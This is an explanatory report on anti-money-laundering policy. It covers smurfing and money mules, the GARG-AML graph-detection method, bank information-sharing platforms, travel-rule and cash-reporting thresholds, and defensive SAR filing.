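Global Witness could count only entries that were visibly wrong. An entry that names the real owner's cousin as the owner looks normal in the data, so nobody knows how common such entries are.

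*Global Shell Games* (2012), an experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested an earlier stage, when firms set up companies for clients. The researchers posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 such firms around the world to ask for an untraceable company. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The results are old, and a firm that did not ask in its first reply might have asked later, but the findings suggest that some false entries begin with the people who form the company.

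Errors in a register matter more when a bank or investigator is trying to connect several companies. If 90% of entries name the true owner and the errors are independent, the chance that all the entries for one person's companies are correct is 81% for two companies and about 59% for five. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest owner will usually give the correct name for all five companies, while someone determined to hide may give a false name for each. A register will therefore connect an honest owner's companies much more reliably than those of someone who is hiding. Where criminals pay other people to open accounts in those people's own names, the register will contain no false entry.

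## Splitting across many people and many banks

In 1980 federal authorities set up Operation Greenback, an anti-money-laundering task force in Miami, and by 1985 Los Angeles had one modelled on it. The Los Angeles investigators pursued smurfs, couriers who went from bank to bank exchanging cash for cashier's checks in amounts just below the reporting threshold. The name came from the hyperactive blue cartoon characters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smurf-Buster Role Makes Banks Edgy* (1985). Another explanation was that the couriers, like the cartoon characters, seemed to be everywhere. Smurfing now means structuring by several people who act for one principal.

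Police said a good smurf could visit 20 banks and launder $150,000 in a day, or $7,500 per bank. The usual commission was 3%, which comes to $4,500 for the day. Many crews were families, because the organiser had to trust each courier with a lot of cash.

In March 1985 a federal court in Los Angeles convicted seven people of laundering $9.1 million through more than 500 bank branches. That averages at most about $18,200 per branch, so the launderers may have visited many branches only two or three times. Investigators learned of the scheme because an officer at one branch became suspicious and tipped off the IRS. A police dog then smelled cocaine on the money.

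### From couriers to money mules

A smurf carried the organiser's cash, but a money mule can do the job by lending out a bank account. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025) describe these networks in *GARG-AML Against Smurfing*. Recruiters look outside the criminal organisation for people who are young or short of money, and promise them quick cash. The mules receive the criminal money in accounts under their own names and soon send it on to an account that the organisation controls. Some account holders don't know they are taking part, because criminals have hacked their accounts.

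Recruited mules pass the bank's identity check and, unlike companies with one owner, may have nothing in common on paper.

Singapore's authorities opened more than 11,000 money laundering investigations in five years, nearly all after complaints from victims of online fraud, according to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) report *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). Sun (2026), in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, reported that most of the investigations concerned low-level mules. FATF found that this approach did little against the foreign organisations behind the fraud. A victim's payment leads investigators to the mule's account, but not necessarily to the person who recruited the mule.

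### Five accounts at five banks

Suppose an organiser controls two business accounts, A and E, and wants to move $27,000 from A to E without drawing attention. A sends $9,000 to each of three mules, B, C and D. Each mule keeps 3% and sends the remaining $8,730 to E on the same day. All five accounts are at different banks, and each bank reviews an account if a day's incoming or outgoing payments exceed a limit. The limits here are invented.

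| Account | Bank | Money in | Money out | Review above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an importer | Bank 1 | – | $27,000 | $50,000 |
| B, a student | Bank 2 | $9,000 | $8,730 | $10,000 |
| C, a student | Bank 3 | $9,000 | $8,730 | $10,000 |
| D, a waiter | Bank 4 | $9,000 | $8,730 | $10,000 |
| E, a wholesaler | Bank 5 | $26,190 | – | $50,000 |

Every account is within its limit. Adding up each person's payments doesn't help, because B, C and D really are three people. Adding up each bank's payments doesn't help either, because each bank has only one of the accounts. FinCEN could make a money transmitter report the combined cash from two agents because the transmitter knew about both payments, but here nobody has records of all six. (A fleet of AI agents with separate spending limits can create a similar gap.)

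Bank 1 sees an importer pay three people, and Bank 5 sees three people pay a wholesaler. Bank 2 has the best chance of noticing something odd, since a student's account there received $9,000 and sent nearly all of it on within a day. But the bank can't see that C and D did the same.

### How GARG-AML scores a network

Graph detection examines who pays whom. The graph is a map of accounts, with a link between any two that have exchanged money. GARG-AML, the method that Deprez and colleagues developed, gives each account a score between −1 and 1 for how closely its surroundings resemble a smurfing network. To score account A, the software:

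1. lists A's direct counterparties (B, C and D) and the accounts two steps away (E);
2. calculates b, the share of possible links between those two groups that actually exist;
3. calculates d, the share of possible links among the direct counterparties, and s, the share among the accounts two steps away;
4. subtracts a weighted average of d and s from b.

With n direct counterparties and k accounts two steps away, the formula is

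score = b − [n(n − 1)d + k(k − 1)s] ÷ [n(n − 1) + k(k − 1)]

In a pure smurfing network, every mule deals with the receiver, so b is 1. The mules don't pay one another, so d is 0. With only one receiver, k is 1 and s drops out of the formula. Account A therefore scores 1, the maximum.

If B and C were flatmates who paid each other for groceries, one of the three possible links among the mules would exist, so d would be one third and A's score would fall to about 0.67. In an example from the paper, an ordinary account with three counterparties and six accounts two steps away scores −0.06, because its neighbors deal with one another about as much as any group of customers would.

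An investigator can check this arithmetic by hand and explain in a SAR why the account looked suspicious. That is harder with a neural network, which is the main reason Deprez and colleagues give for using a simple score.

But no bank in the example could calculate A's score alone. Bank 1 knows that A paid B, C and D but not whom those three paid, so it can't identify any accounts two steps from A. If Banks 1 and 5 combined their records, they would have all six payments, because every payment either starts at A or ends at E.

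### How well it works

The researchers tested the method on 66 randomly generated networks of roughly 100 to 100,000 accounts each, in which they planted smurfing schemes with two to ten mules. On average, about half of the ten highest-scoring accounts in a network belonged to a scheme. When the researchers trained decision trees (models that learn a series of yes-or-no rules from labelled examples) on the scores, more than nine in ten did. FlowScope and AutoAudit, two earlier smurfing detectors, were wrong about more than half of the accounts they flagged.

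These averages make the score look better than it is, because in a third of the networks between 40% and 74% of all accounts took part in laundering. The score also worked badly when the planted schemes used accounts that already had other payments, as a recruited student's account might. It ranked an account from such a scheme above another account only about 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. A decision tree raised this to 74%.

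A more realistic test used data from an IBM simulation of people, companies and banks. The smaller of two data sets had 515,080 accounts and about 5.1 million transactions. Deprez and colleagues compared GARG-AML with GraphSAGE, a neural network that learns from labelled accounts and their neighbors. The table shows how many of the 1,000 accounts that each method ranked most suspicious were launderers, meaning that more than 10% of their transactions were laundering.

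| Method | Launderers in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Picking at random | 4 or 5 |
| FlowScope | 4 |
| GARG-AML score | 16 |
| Decision tree using GARG-AML scores | 163 |
| GraphSAGE, knowing only each account's number of counterparties | 40 |
| GraphSAGE, also knowing amounts, currencies and counterparties' banks | 717 |

AutoAudit ran out of memory. GARG-AML was at a disadvantage because it looks for two smurfing patterns, and about three quarters of the laundering in these data followed neither. For the pattern in the example above, where money spreads out to mules and comes back together, the decision tree found 122 accounts and the better-informed GraphSAGE found 153.

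GraphSAGE performed much better once it had the amounts and other transaction details, which suggests that GARG-AML loses a lot by ignoring them, though the simulation may also have made criminal amounts easier to recognise than they really are. GARG-AML also ignores timing. If an employer pays three staff and all three pay the same electricity company, the employer also scores 1 if the data include no other payments. A bank could reduce such mistakes by scoring only payments made within a few days of one another, or by having an analyst look at the amounts.

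GARG-AML also covers only one layer of mules, so it can miss schemes in which mules pay other mules before the money reaches the receiver. Deprez and colleagues reply that each extra layer costs the organiser more in fees and requires more trust. The fees don't seem like much of an obstacle, since at the 1985 commission of 3%, a second layer would reduce the organiser's share only from 97% to about 94%. The risk that a mule keeps the money is probably a better reason to avoid extra layers.

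The study also tested what happens when banks can't see the whole network. The largest simulated bank could see, on average, only 7% of the accounts two steps away from its customers. Pooling the 50 largest banks raised this to 42%. The pooled banks ranked accounts about as well as with the full network, but that was only modestly better than chance. The largest bank alone had no reliable signal. The simulation also had 30,528 banks, half of them with no more than four customers. These results therefore support combining records less strongly than the theory does.

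### Voluntary sharing in the United States

In the 1980s, a bank that reported a customer to the police risked being sued. A security officer at a Maryland bank called the police because Maurice Waller had brought in $800 in sequentially numbered bills. Police arrested Waller on suspicion of robbery, but the money was his tax refund, which he had cashed at the Treasury. Waller sued the bank for invasion of privacy and won. The Los Angeles Times reported that a presidential commission wanted Congress to protect banks from such lawsuits if they had acted in good faith.

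Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gives similar protection to banks that share information with one another. Banks that register with FinCEN may exchange information about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. Bank 2 could ask Bank 1 about the importer that paid its student $9,000. Bank 1 doesn't have to answer, and neither bank may reveal whether it has filed a SAR. Morrison Foerster noted that FinCEN issued guidance on sharing information across borders in September 2025.

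The privacy objection is that a bank can share a customer's financial details without telling her. To protect privacy, the law limits banks to certain uses of the information, such as deciding whether to file a report or keep an account, and requires them to keep it secure. It doesn't require them to publish the results of their exchanges, so it is hard to tell how many networks they have found this way.

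### Singapore's shared platform

In April 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched a platform called COSMIC with six major banks. MAS (2024) said the platform was meant to stop criminals from exploiting the fact that each bank sees only its own accounts.

A bank may share a customer's information only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows objectively defined signs of suspicion, according to ZDNET's *Banks in Singapore begin sharing data to combat financial crime*. The platform first covered three risks: the misuse of companies and other legal entities, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It could therefore help with the importer and the wholesaler in the example, but it was not designed mainly for students who lend out their accounts.

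Sun reported that in its first year, COSMIC led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and detect two suspicious networks. Two networks is a small number, though one network can include many accounts. The number of closures is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how many of those customers had done anything wrong.

One bank's suspicion about a customer can now reach five other banks. The Edge Singapore reported that, as a safeguard, a bank should not close an account solely because of what it learned through COSMIC, even if the customer is on the platform's watchlist. A bank that shares information with reasonable care and in good faith is protected from civil suits, according to MAS's *Explanatory Brief for Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill 2023* (2023). This protection makes banks more willing to share but leaves a wrongly suspected customer with less recourse.

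Perera, an opposition member of parliament, objected in *On the Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Bill* that the bill explained when a bank may share information but did not make clear when it must. A bank that is unsure may share too little to be useful, or share doubtful cases to be safe.

MAS plans to add more banks and more types of crime within two years, while trying to avoid unnecessary account closures, according to Fintech News Singapore. It is also considering a system that would not have to wait for one bank to become suspicious. GRC Report's *FATF Praises Singapore’s Financial Crime Framework as City-State Expands AI-Driven AML Defenses* describes a pilot that pooled past transactions from five banks and replaced account details with codes. *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026) reported in November 2026 that MAS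 would begin a study early in 2027 to plan such a system for the whole industry.

### Joint monitoring in the Netherlands and the EU's new rules

Five Dutch banks had already tried joint monitoring through Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, which they founded in 2020. It combined their business customers' transactions, replaced identifying details with codes, and looked for unusual patterns across the banks. When it found one, it alerted the banks concerned, which could then investigate their own customers.

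In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority objected to a bill that would have given joint monitoring a broader legal basis, and warned of mass surveillance by banks. Nearly all the people whose payments such a system analyses are innocent. The codes give them some privacy, because analysts can look for patterns without seeing names, but a person's regular payments can be distinctive enough to identify them. Supporters argued that banks can't find these networks on their own.

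The banks began winding the project down in 2024 because the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation did not allow it to continue in that form. The project covered business customers, so it offers little evidence on how well joint monitoring would find mules with personal accounts.

Article 75 of that regulation, which takes effect in July 2027, allows banks to form partnerships with one another and with public authorities. The partners may share information mainly about higher-risk customers and customers whose risk they need more information to judge. They must assess the effect on data protection before they start, and a bank may not rely only on a partner's information when deciding what to do about a customer. There are no results yet.

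Like COSMIC and the American law, these partnerships generally need one bank to have a reason for concern first. This requirement limits them less against large networks. If each mule independently has a 10% chance of making their own bank suspicious, the chance that at least one bank becomes suspicious is 27% with three mules and 65% with ten. Bank 2 could then ask about A and E, and find C and D through them. If it only closed B's account, the organiser would just need to recruit another student.

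## Lowering or removing the threshold, 2019 to 2026

Banks pool their records to reconnect payments that someone has already split. A regulator can instead make splitting less useful by lowering the threshold. If a duty applies to every payment, nobody can avoid it by making smaller ones. The EU adopted a rule with no threshold for crypto transfers in 2023. The United States proposed a much lower threshold for cross-border transfers in 2020 but abandoned the proposal in 2026. At that time, some members of Congress were also pressing to raise the $10,000 threshold for cash.

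### The travel rule

Both changes concern the travel rule, the duty to send the payer's and payee's identities with a transfer. FinCEN issued the American version in January 1995, along with a record-keeping rule it wrote with the Federal Reserve. Both rules apply to transfers of $3,000 or more.

Suppose a woman in Chicago wires $5,000 to her brother in Manila from a money transmitter's shop. Under the rules described in the Federal Register (2020), the transmitter records her name and address, the amount, the date, her instructions and the institution that will pay her brother. It also records his name, address and account number if she provides them. If she is not an established customer, it must verify her identity. It then sends the information with the payment, and any intermediary institution passes on what it receives.

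The rules require records of the transfer that investigators can follow later, but nobody reports it to the government. If someone sends $2,500 this week and $2,500 next week, neither transfer reaches the threshold, so there may be no records to follow.

FATF's international standard is stricter. It lets countries choose a threshold of up to 1,000 dollars or euros for cross-border transfers, which mainly affects verification. Below the threshold, the payment should still carry both parties' names and account numbers, but institutions don't have to check their accuracy unless they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing.

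In June 2019 FATF extended the travel rule to companies that transfer crypto for their customers. These companies must obtain the sender's and recipient's identities, share them with the company at the other end and give them to the authorities on request. In June 2025 FATF revised its payment-transparency standard so that cross-border payments between individuals carry more uniform information. This requirement again applies above 1,000 dollars or euros.

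### Every crypto transfer in the European Union

The EU decided not to use the optional threshold for crypto. According to CryptoSlate (2026), its Transfer of Funds Regulation has applied to crypto transfers of any size since December 30, 2024. If someone sends €40 in bitcoin from an exchange in Vienna to a friend's account at an exchange in Madrid, the Vienna exchange must send the Madrid exchange information identifying both people. For an ordinary bank transfer within the EU, an account number can be enough.

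The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) justifies the difference mainly on the grounds that crypto transfers are easy to split. Software can quickly send a large sum as many small transfers through addresses that seem unrelated, some used only once. An exchange can't easily tell that one person controls thirty addresses, whereas a teller may remember a customer who comes back three times in a day.

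The regulation also mentions volatile prices, which make it harder to add up linked transfers. Suppose someone sends 0.005 bitcoin three times in a week. The three transfers are worth €1,200 at €80,000 per bitcoin, but only €900 if the price has dropped to €60,000 by the end of the week. Under a €1,000 threshold, the exchange would need another rule for which price to use.

With no threshold, an exchange doesn't have to decide which transfers belong together or what they were worth. Nershi found no bunching on exchanges that checked everyone, which supports this approach.

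The rule applies only when a company handles the transfer. It doesn't cover payments people make directly to each other from self-held wallets, which are crypto wallets they control themselves.

If a customer moves more than €1,000 from a self-held wallet to an exchange, Article 16 of the regulation (European Union, 2023) requires the exchange to assess whether the wallet really belongs to that customer. This brings back a threshold, and with it a reason to split transfers. But exchanges will not be able to ignore smaller amounts entirely, because the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation will require them to assess the risk of transfers to and from self-held wallets and respond in proportion, as Minto, Kosse and colleagues (2026) explain in *From cash to crypto*.

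### The American proposal for a $250 threshold

In October 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the $3,000 threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States. The threshold for domestic transfers would have stayed at $3,000. The agencies also proposed stating explicitly that both rules cover crypto, as FinCEN had said in guidance the year before.

Their main evidence came from about 2,000 SARs that money transmitters filed between 2016 and 2019 and that FinCEN linked to possible terrorist financing. The reports mentioned about 1.29 million transfers, 99% of them cross-border. The average transfer was $509 and the median was $255. The table shows roughly how many of these transfers different thresholds would cover.

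| Threshold | Share of the suspect transfers covered |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | Less than 12% |
| Above $500 | 29% |
| Above $300 | 43% |
| $250 | At least half |
| None | All |

FinCEN rejected a $1,000 threshold because it would miss so many of these transfers. A smaller set of reports that FinCEN linked to fentanyl trafficking showed a similar pattern, with a median of $283. The agencies also cited prosecutions, including one of an Ohio man who had wired $250 to a terrorist organisation.

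These figures show that suspect transfers are often small, but they don't show how often small transfers are suspect. Many people send their families a few hundred dollars at a time. The transmitters must also have noticed and recorded the suspect transfers without a lower threshold, because they reported them. The agencies replied that other institutions might miss such transfers or keep no records, and that a pattern may become clear only when someone puts the records together. This reply is a better argument for a low threshold than the figures are, because an investigator can't add up transfers that nobody recorded.

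The Justice Department had warned the agencies in 2006 that some criminals would respond to a lower threshold by splitting their transfers further, and that the resulting small transfers would be hard to tell from legitimate ones. It still supported lowering the threshold. FinCEN considered a threshold of zero, which would have addressed the concern about splitting, but thought that collecting and verifying information on tiny transfers could be a substantial burden for small businesses.

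### What the proposal would have cost

The agencies estimated that the new records would take about 3.3 million hours of work a year, which would cost $79.6 million at $24 an hour, excluding new computer systems. They calculated that the rule would justify this cost if it reduced the annual chance of a $30 billion terrorist attack by about a quarter of a percentage point, equivalent to preventing one such attack about every 380 years. The agencies had no estimate of how many attacks the records would prevent.

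The change would have created more work for some institutions than for others. Almost all banks that commented in 2006 already kept records of every transfer, while many money transmitters kept them only for transfers of about $1,000 or more. The law firm Skadden (2020) expected transmitters and crypto companies to have the most difficulty, because they deal more often with people who are not established customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Seeks to Expand Scope of Information Collection and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2020), transmitters would have had to collect a Social Security number, among other details, from every consumer who started a covered transfer of $250 or more. The banks' trade association also opposed the change and asked the agencies to consider the burden on institutions that offer wire transfers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Urges Withdrawal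 of Proposed Rule Lowering Reporting Threshold for Funds Transfers* (2020).

The agencies estimated what the change would cost institutions but not how it would harm their customers. Coin Center's *Comments to the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2020) pointed out that the word "privacy" never appeared in the proposal. The agencies also did not consider whether the change would most affect vulnerable people who depend on small transfers. Coin Center, which campaigns for the freedom to use cryptocurrency, calculated that $250 was worth about as much as $40 in 1971, around the time the government's power to collect such records first came before the courts. Collecting more records also increases the number that can leak, and Coin Center noted that someone had recently leaked more than 2,000 SARs, describing over 200,000 transactions, to journalists.

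This objection seems right. A few years of $300 transfers can show whom someone supports abroad and when they are short of money, even though a single transfer reveals little. The agencies could have decided that the records justified this loss of privacy, but they needed to weigh it first.

### Two withdrawals in 2026

FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew the $250 proposal on November 9, 2026. They had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Some commenters warned that the change would burden small institutions, make it harder to send money home and push people toward services with less oversight. Others wanted a threshold above $3,000 to make up for inflation since 1995.

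The agencies said they made this decision because time had passed and crypto markets and the law had changed. Those reasons don't show whether $250 was too low. To try again, the agencies will have to ask for new comments.

A month earlier, on October 5, FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn another proposal, which would have required financial institutions to keep records, verify identities and file reports for certain transactions with self-held wallets. It cited the comments it had received and the Trump administration's "deregulatory agenda".

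The European rule also affects American crypto companies. If a customer in Boston sends €500 to an exchange in Madrid, the Spanish exchange must make sure under EU law that the sender's details are included, even though the transfer is far below the American threshold. The agencies predicted in 2020 that American companies with international business would probably have to follow the stricter foreign rules whatever the United States did.

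### Cash reports from $200 on the southwest border

In March 2025, while the $250 proposal was still pending, FinCEN ordered money services businesses, such as check cashers and currency exchanges, in certain areas along the border with Mexico to file CTRs for cash transactions of $200 or more. The usual requirement covers only those above $10,000.

FinCEN raised the $200 threshold to $1,000 in September 2025. PolicyRisk's *Southwest Border Money Shops Face New Cash-Tracking Rules* (2025) summarises the order. Businesses had 30 days to file each report instead of the usual 15, but had to check identification and keep records much as they would for any other CTR. By September 2025, court injunctions had exempted certain businesses in parts of Texas and in San Diego and Imperial counties in California.

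The area covered by the order has also shrunk. When FinCEN reissued the order on September 2, 2026, it kept the $1,000 threshold but dropped the counties in California and Arizona, Morrison Foerster reported. In Texas and New Mexico, the order now covers particular zip codes instead of whole counties. It runs until March 1, 2027.

Suppose a small currency exchange handles 100 cash transactions a day, of which 60 are for at least $200 and 10 are for at least $1,000. If each report takes ten minutes, the first version of the order would require ten hours of work a day, more than one full-time employee can do, and the second would require less than two.

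The lower threshold does make splitting more laborious. Someone with $5,000 in cash would need at least 26 transactions to keep each one below $200, but only six to keep each below $1,000. Few people would stand in line 26 times, and a clerk would probably notice anyone who did. With crypto, though, a program can make 26 transfers almost as easily as six, and so could an AI agent that pays in stablecoins. A low threshold can therefore discourage people from splitting cash, but the EU had good reason to remove the threshold for crypto entirely.

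The border orders are of limited use as an experiment because FinCEN changed the places covered as well as the amount, and the injunctions left gaps. A customer could also avoid the order by going to a business outside the area, which became easier when coverage shrank to zip codes. To learn whether the $200 reports were worth the trouble, FinCEN would have to compare how often investigators used reports below and above $1,000, and find out how many customers took their cash elsewhere.

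### When a zero threshold is worth its cost

A zero threshold removes the benefit of splitting a payment to avoid one particular duty. It does much less against an organiser who recruits money mules, because the records will correctly name the mules but not the organiser.

The burden of a zero threshold depends largely on who does the extra work. An exchange usually already has its customer's details, and its software can attach them to a €40 transfer in the same way as to a €40,000 one. In a shop that serves strangers, a clerk has to ask for identification and type in the answers every time. The EU's rule for exchanges is therefore much easier to defend than a zero threshold for cash would be.

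The travel rule is also less intrusive than the border orders, because companies keep the information until an authority asks for it, whereas a CTR on a $200 transaction goes straight into a government database. But the European rule still creates records about millions of people whom nobody suspects, and hackers may attack the companies that hold those records.

Some of those people may move to channels with fewer controls. Minto and colleagues call this a "waterbed effect", because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. They expect criminals, and some honest people who value their privacy, to prefer payments that no company handles, such as cash and self-held crypto. They also note that the EU's €10,000 limit on cash payments has no equivalent for self-held wallets. They argue from incentives and a reading of EU law, and do not measure how many people have moved.

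Regulators have long worried that low thresholds could drive transactions underground. FATF tells countries to keep thresholds low but to consider this risk and the importance of letting everyone use financial services. The EU gives a similar reason for requiring checks on the details of ordinary transfers only above €1,000 in most cases.

A regulator can reduce these costs by dividing the duty in two, as FATF's standard for ordinary transfers does. Every payment must include the payer's and payee's names, which costs little, while the more expensive identity checks start at a threshold. People can still split payments to avoid the checks, but the small payments remain on record, so an investigator can add them up later.

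The American agencies considered something similar in 2020, when they asked for comments on a version that would apply from $250 but would not make transmitters collect Social Security numbers from unfamiliar customers for transfers below $3,000. Under that version, the woman in Chicago could have sent her brother $300 with both their names attached, without giving a clerk her Social Security number.

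## Defensive filing and the dispute over raising thresholds

US financial institutions filed 20.5 million CTRs and 4.7 million SARs in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Some of the SARs are defensive filings, in which a bank reports a doubtful case mainly to avoid a penalty for not reporting it. Inflation adds to the number of CTRs by pushing more ordinary transactions over $10,000 every year.

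### When only silence is punished

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Előd Takáts, 2006) models defensive filing as a game between a bank and the government over a single transaction that may be money laundering.

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a high or low signal, which is right more often than wrong.
2. The bank decides whether to report the transaction, which also costs money.
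3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The bank can never be certain that a transaction is innocent, and its report can't convey how suspicious it is. It pays a fine for missing a launderer but nothing for reporting an honest customer. It will therefore report even a low-signal transaction if

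β × I × F > c

where β is the chance that a low-signal transaction is laundering, I is the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 90 laundering transfers and 990 innocent ones. Monitoring costs $2 per transfer and a report costs $100. The government investigates as much as is worthwhile given the information in the reports. With these invented figures, the model gives the following results.

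| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Does not monitor | 0 | 9 |
| $1 million | Reports high signals only | 1,080 | 67 |
| $20 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 9 |

The highest fine works no better than the lowest, because the government learns as little from a report on every transfer as from no reports. The government also investigates less in the last row, since most of its effort would go on innocent customers. If it spent as much as in the middle row, it would uncover about 24 cases, still far fewer than 67.

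Takáts proposes two main remedies, lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. With the $20 million fine, not reporting a low-signal transfer costs the bank about $224 on average, while reporting it costs $100. A $130 fee would raise the cost of reporting to $230, making it cheaper not to report. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, because the fee is meant to discourage weak reports, not to raise revenue. Takáts also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well.

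The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm would lead the government to investigate harder, so a bank that did not report laundering would be more likely to be fined.

Choosing the amounts is difficult because a regulator doesn't know how accurate a bank's signal is or how much laundering it misses. A fee that is too high would discourage useful reports.

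### Evidence for and against crying wolf

Takáts compared the model with American figures. Banks and other depository institutions increased their SAR filings by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

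This matches the model's prediction, but the data cover only a few years, and prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as the shift of attention to terrorism after September 2001.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), however, used Italian data on inspections and on the number and quality of banks' reports, and found that inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities intervened afterwards. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two results are compatible if Italian banks had been monitoring too little, because in the model more pressure helps until it becomes excessive.

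A SAR includes a written explanation, so the assumption that a report is only a yes-or-no signal is also too strong. An investigator can tell a detailed account of a fraud from a vague note about cash. Sorting the reports takes time, but the strong ones still have some value even when many others are weak.

### The October 2025 answers on deposits near $10,000

Doubtful SARs often concern cash just below the CTR threshold. GAO found that financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring on SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, Treasury under secretary John Hurley called the time and money spent on such reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

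FinCEN (2025) and four banking agencies confirmed in answers published on October 9, 2025, that a cash transaction near $10,000 does not require a SAR unless the bank suspects, or has reason to suspect, that the customer is evading a report.

Suppose a florist deposits $9,500 in cash every Monday. The amount alone does not require her bank to file a SAR. If she brings $11,000 one Monday, hears that the bank will report it and takes back $1,500, the bank has good reason to suspect structuring and must file one.

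The answers do not settle the harder cases, where a pattern of deposits can itself be a reason for suspicion, as it was in the IRS seizure cases. FinCEN does not say how many deposits, or how close to the threshold, would be enough. It also states that the answers change no legal requirement and that banks must still have programs designed to detect structuring. In terms of Takáts's model, the answers may make a fine for not filing seem less likely, but a bank that misjudges a pattern can still be fined.

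Another answer is an example of how defensive habits form. In October 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to treat this suggestion as a duty to re-examine the customer after every SAR. FinCEN corrected the misunderstanding in these answers, 25 years later.

### How many cash reports investigators open

For its December 2024 study of CTRs, GAO analysed FinCEN's records of the 167 million reports filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. It checked which ones law enforcement agencies had opened in FinCEN's search portal, and obtained what data it could from five agencies that keep their own copies. It also surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, 60% of which replied, and interviewed banks, trade groups and privacy experts.

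By the end of the ten years, agencies had used the portal to open about 5.4% of the reports. They had had more time to open the older reports, but had still opened only 7.6% of those from 2014. In 2023 alone, agencies used the portal or their own systems to open about 4 million of the 167 million reports, or less than 3%. The 5.4% counts only the portal, so the true share for the decade is probably higher, but no figure covers all the systems over that period.

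Whether a report was "opened" is also an imprecise measure of whether anyone read it. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or can read the main details in a list of search results without opening any.

Agencies opened some kinds of report much more often than others. In 2023 they opened 9.8% of the CTRs that money services businesses had filed in the previous five years, compared with 2.7% of those from banks and other depository institutions. Among the reports of the whole decade, they opened 3.4% of those above $50,000 and about 2.2% of those below. They opened 1.5% of the reports on gas stations.

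### Why an unopened report can still matter

Suppose a man deposits $14,000 in cash at a small bank in 2021, and nobody opens the CTR the bank files. In 2026, detectives investigating him for drug trafficking search CTRs for his name. The report leads them to an account they did not know about, and they can then request its full records. Nobody could have predicted in 2021 which of that year's reports would be useful, so a low share of opened reports doesn't show that the rest were a waste.

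Investigators mostly use CTRs in this way. GAO estimated that 47% of agencies search them as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution, and about three quarters considered the account information very important. Some officials said the reports are useful even to people who never read them, because criminals who try to avoid a CTR may structure their deposits and be reported in a SAR.

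About 90% of agencies said they could have used SARs instead of CTRs in their investigations, and 64% said they could have done so with similar efficiency. That weakens the case for CTRs, although some of those SARs were filed only because customers were trying to avoid a CTR.

The crying wolf problem therefore applies more to SARs than to CTRs. If analysts have to read every SAR, each weak one takes time from the others. A computer can search 20 million CTRs a year without anyone reading them, so an extra report does little harm to the search beyond adding some false matches. Unnecessary CTRs mainly burden the institutions that prepare them and the customers whose details go into the database.

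Estimates of the first cost vary widely. From FinCEN's figures, GAO calculated an average of about $3.40 per CTR. Three of the bank and credit union representatives it interviewed thought FinCEN's estimates were reasonable, while others put the cost at $10 to $81. For the 20.9 million reports filed in fiscal year 2023, these estimates imply a total cost of between $71 million and $1.7 billion. FinCEN has reason to understate the cost because it imposes the requirement, and the banks have reason to overstate it because they want relief. The banks' specific complaint is that FinCEN's estimate of about eight minutes per report leaves out reviews by managers and compliance staff.

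### What $10,000 was worth in 1970

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, and GAO calculated that this amount was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. Consumer prices rose by almost 8% between 1970 and 1972, so $10,000 in 1970 was worth about $78,500 in 2023 dollars. If prices have risen by about 3% a year since 2023, the 1970 amount would be equivalent to roughly $86,000 in late 2026.

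Inflation makes a fixed threshold stricter every year, even though no one decides to tighten it. In 1972, the $10,000 in cash that required a bank to file could buy several new cars. By 2026, $10,000 bought only about as much as $1,260 did in 1972. The number of CTRs rose 62%, from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, although GAO notes that better software for adding up transactions may also have contributed.

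The argument for keeping the threshold at $10,000 has to rest on how useful the reports are today, because the original decision was about a much larger sum in real terms. This doesn't prove that the threshold should be $80,000 or more. The Treasury might have chosen too high a figure in 1972, and large cash payments may be more unusual now that people can pay by card or phone.

### The bills to raise it to $30,000

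Two bills would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000, which is still well under half of its 1972 value.

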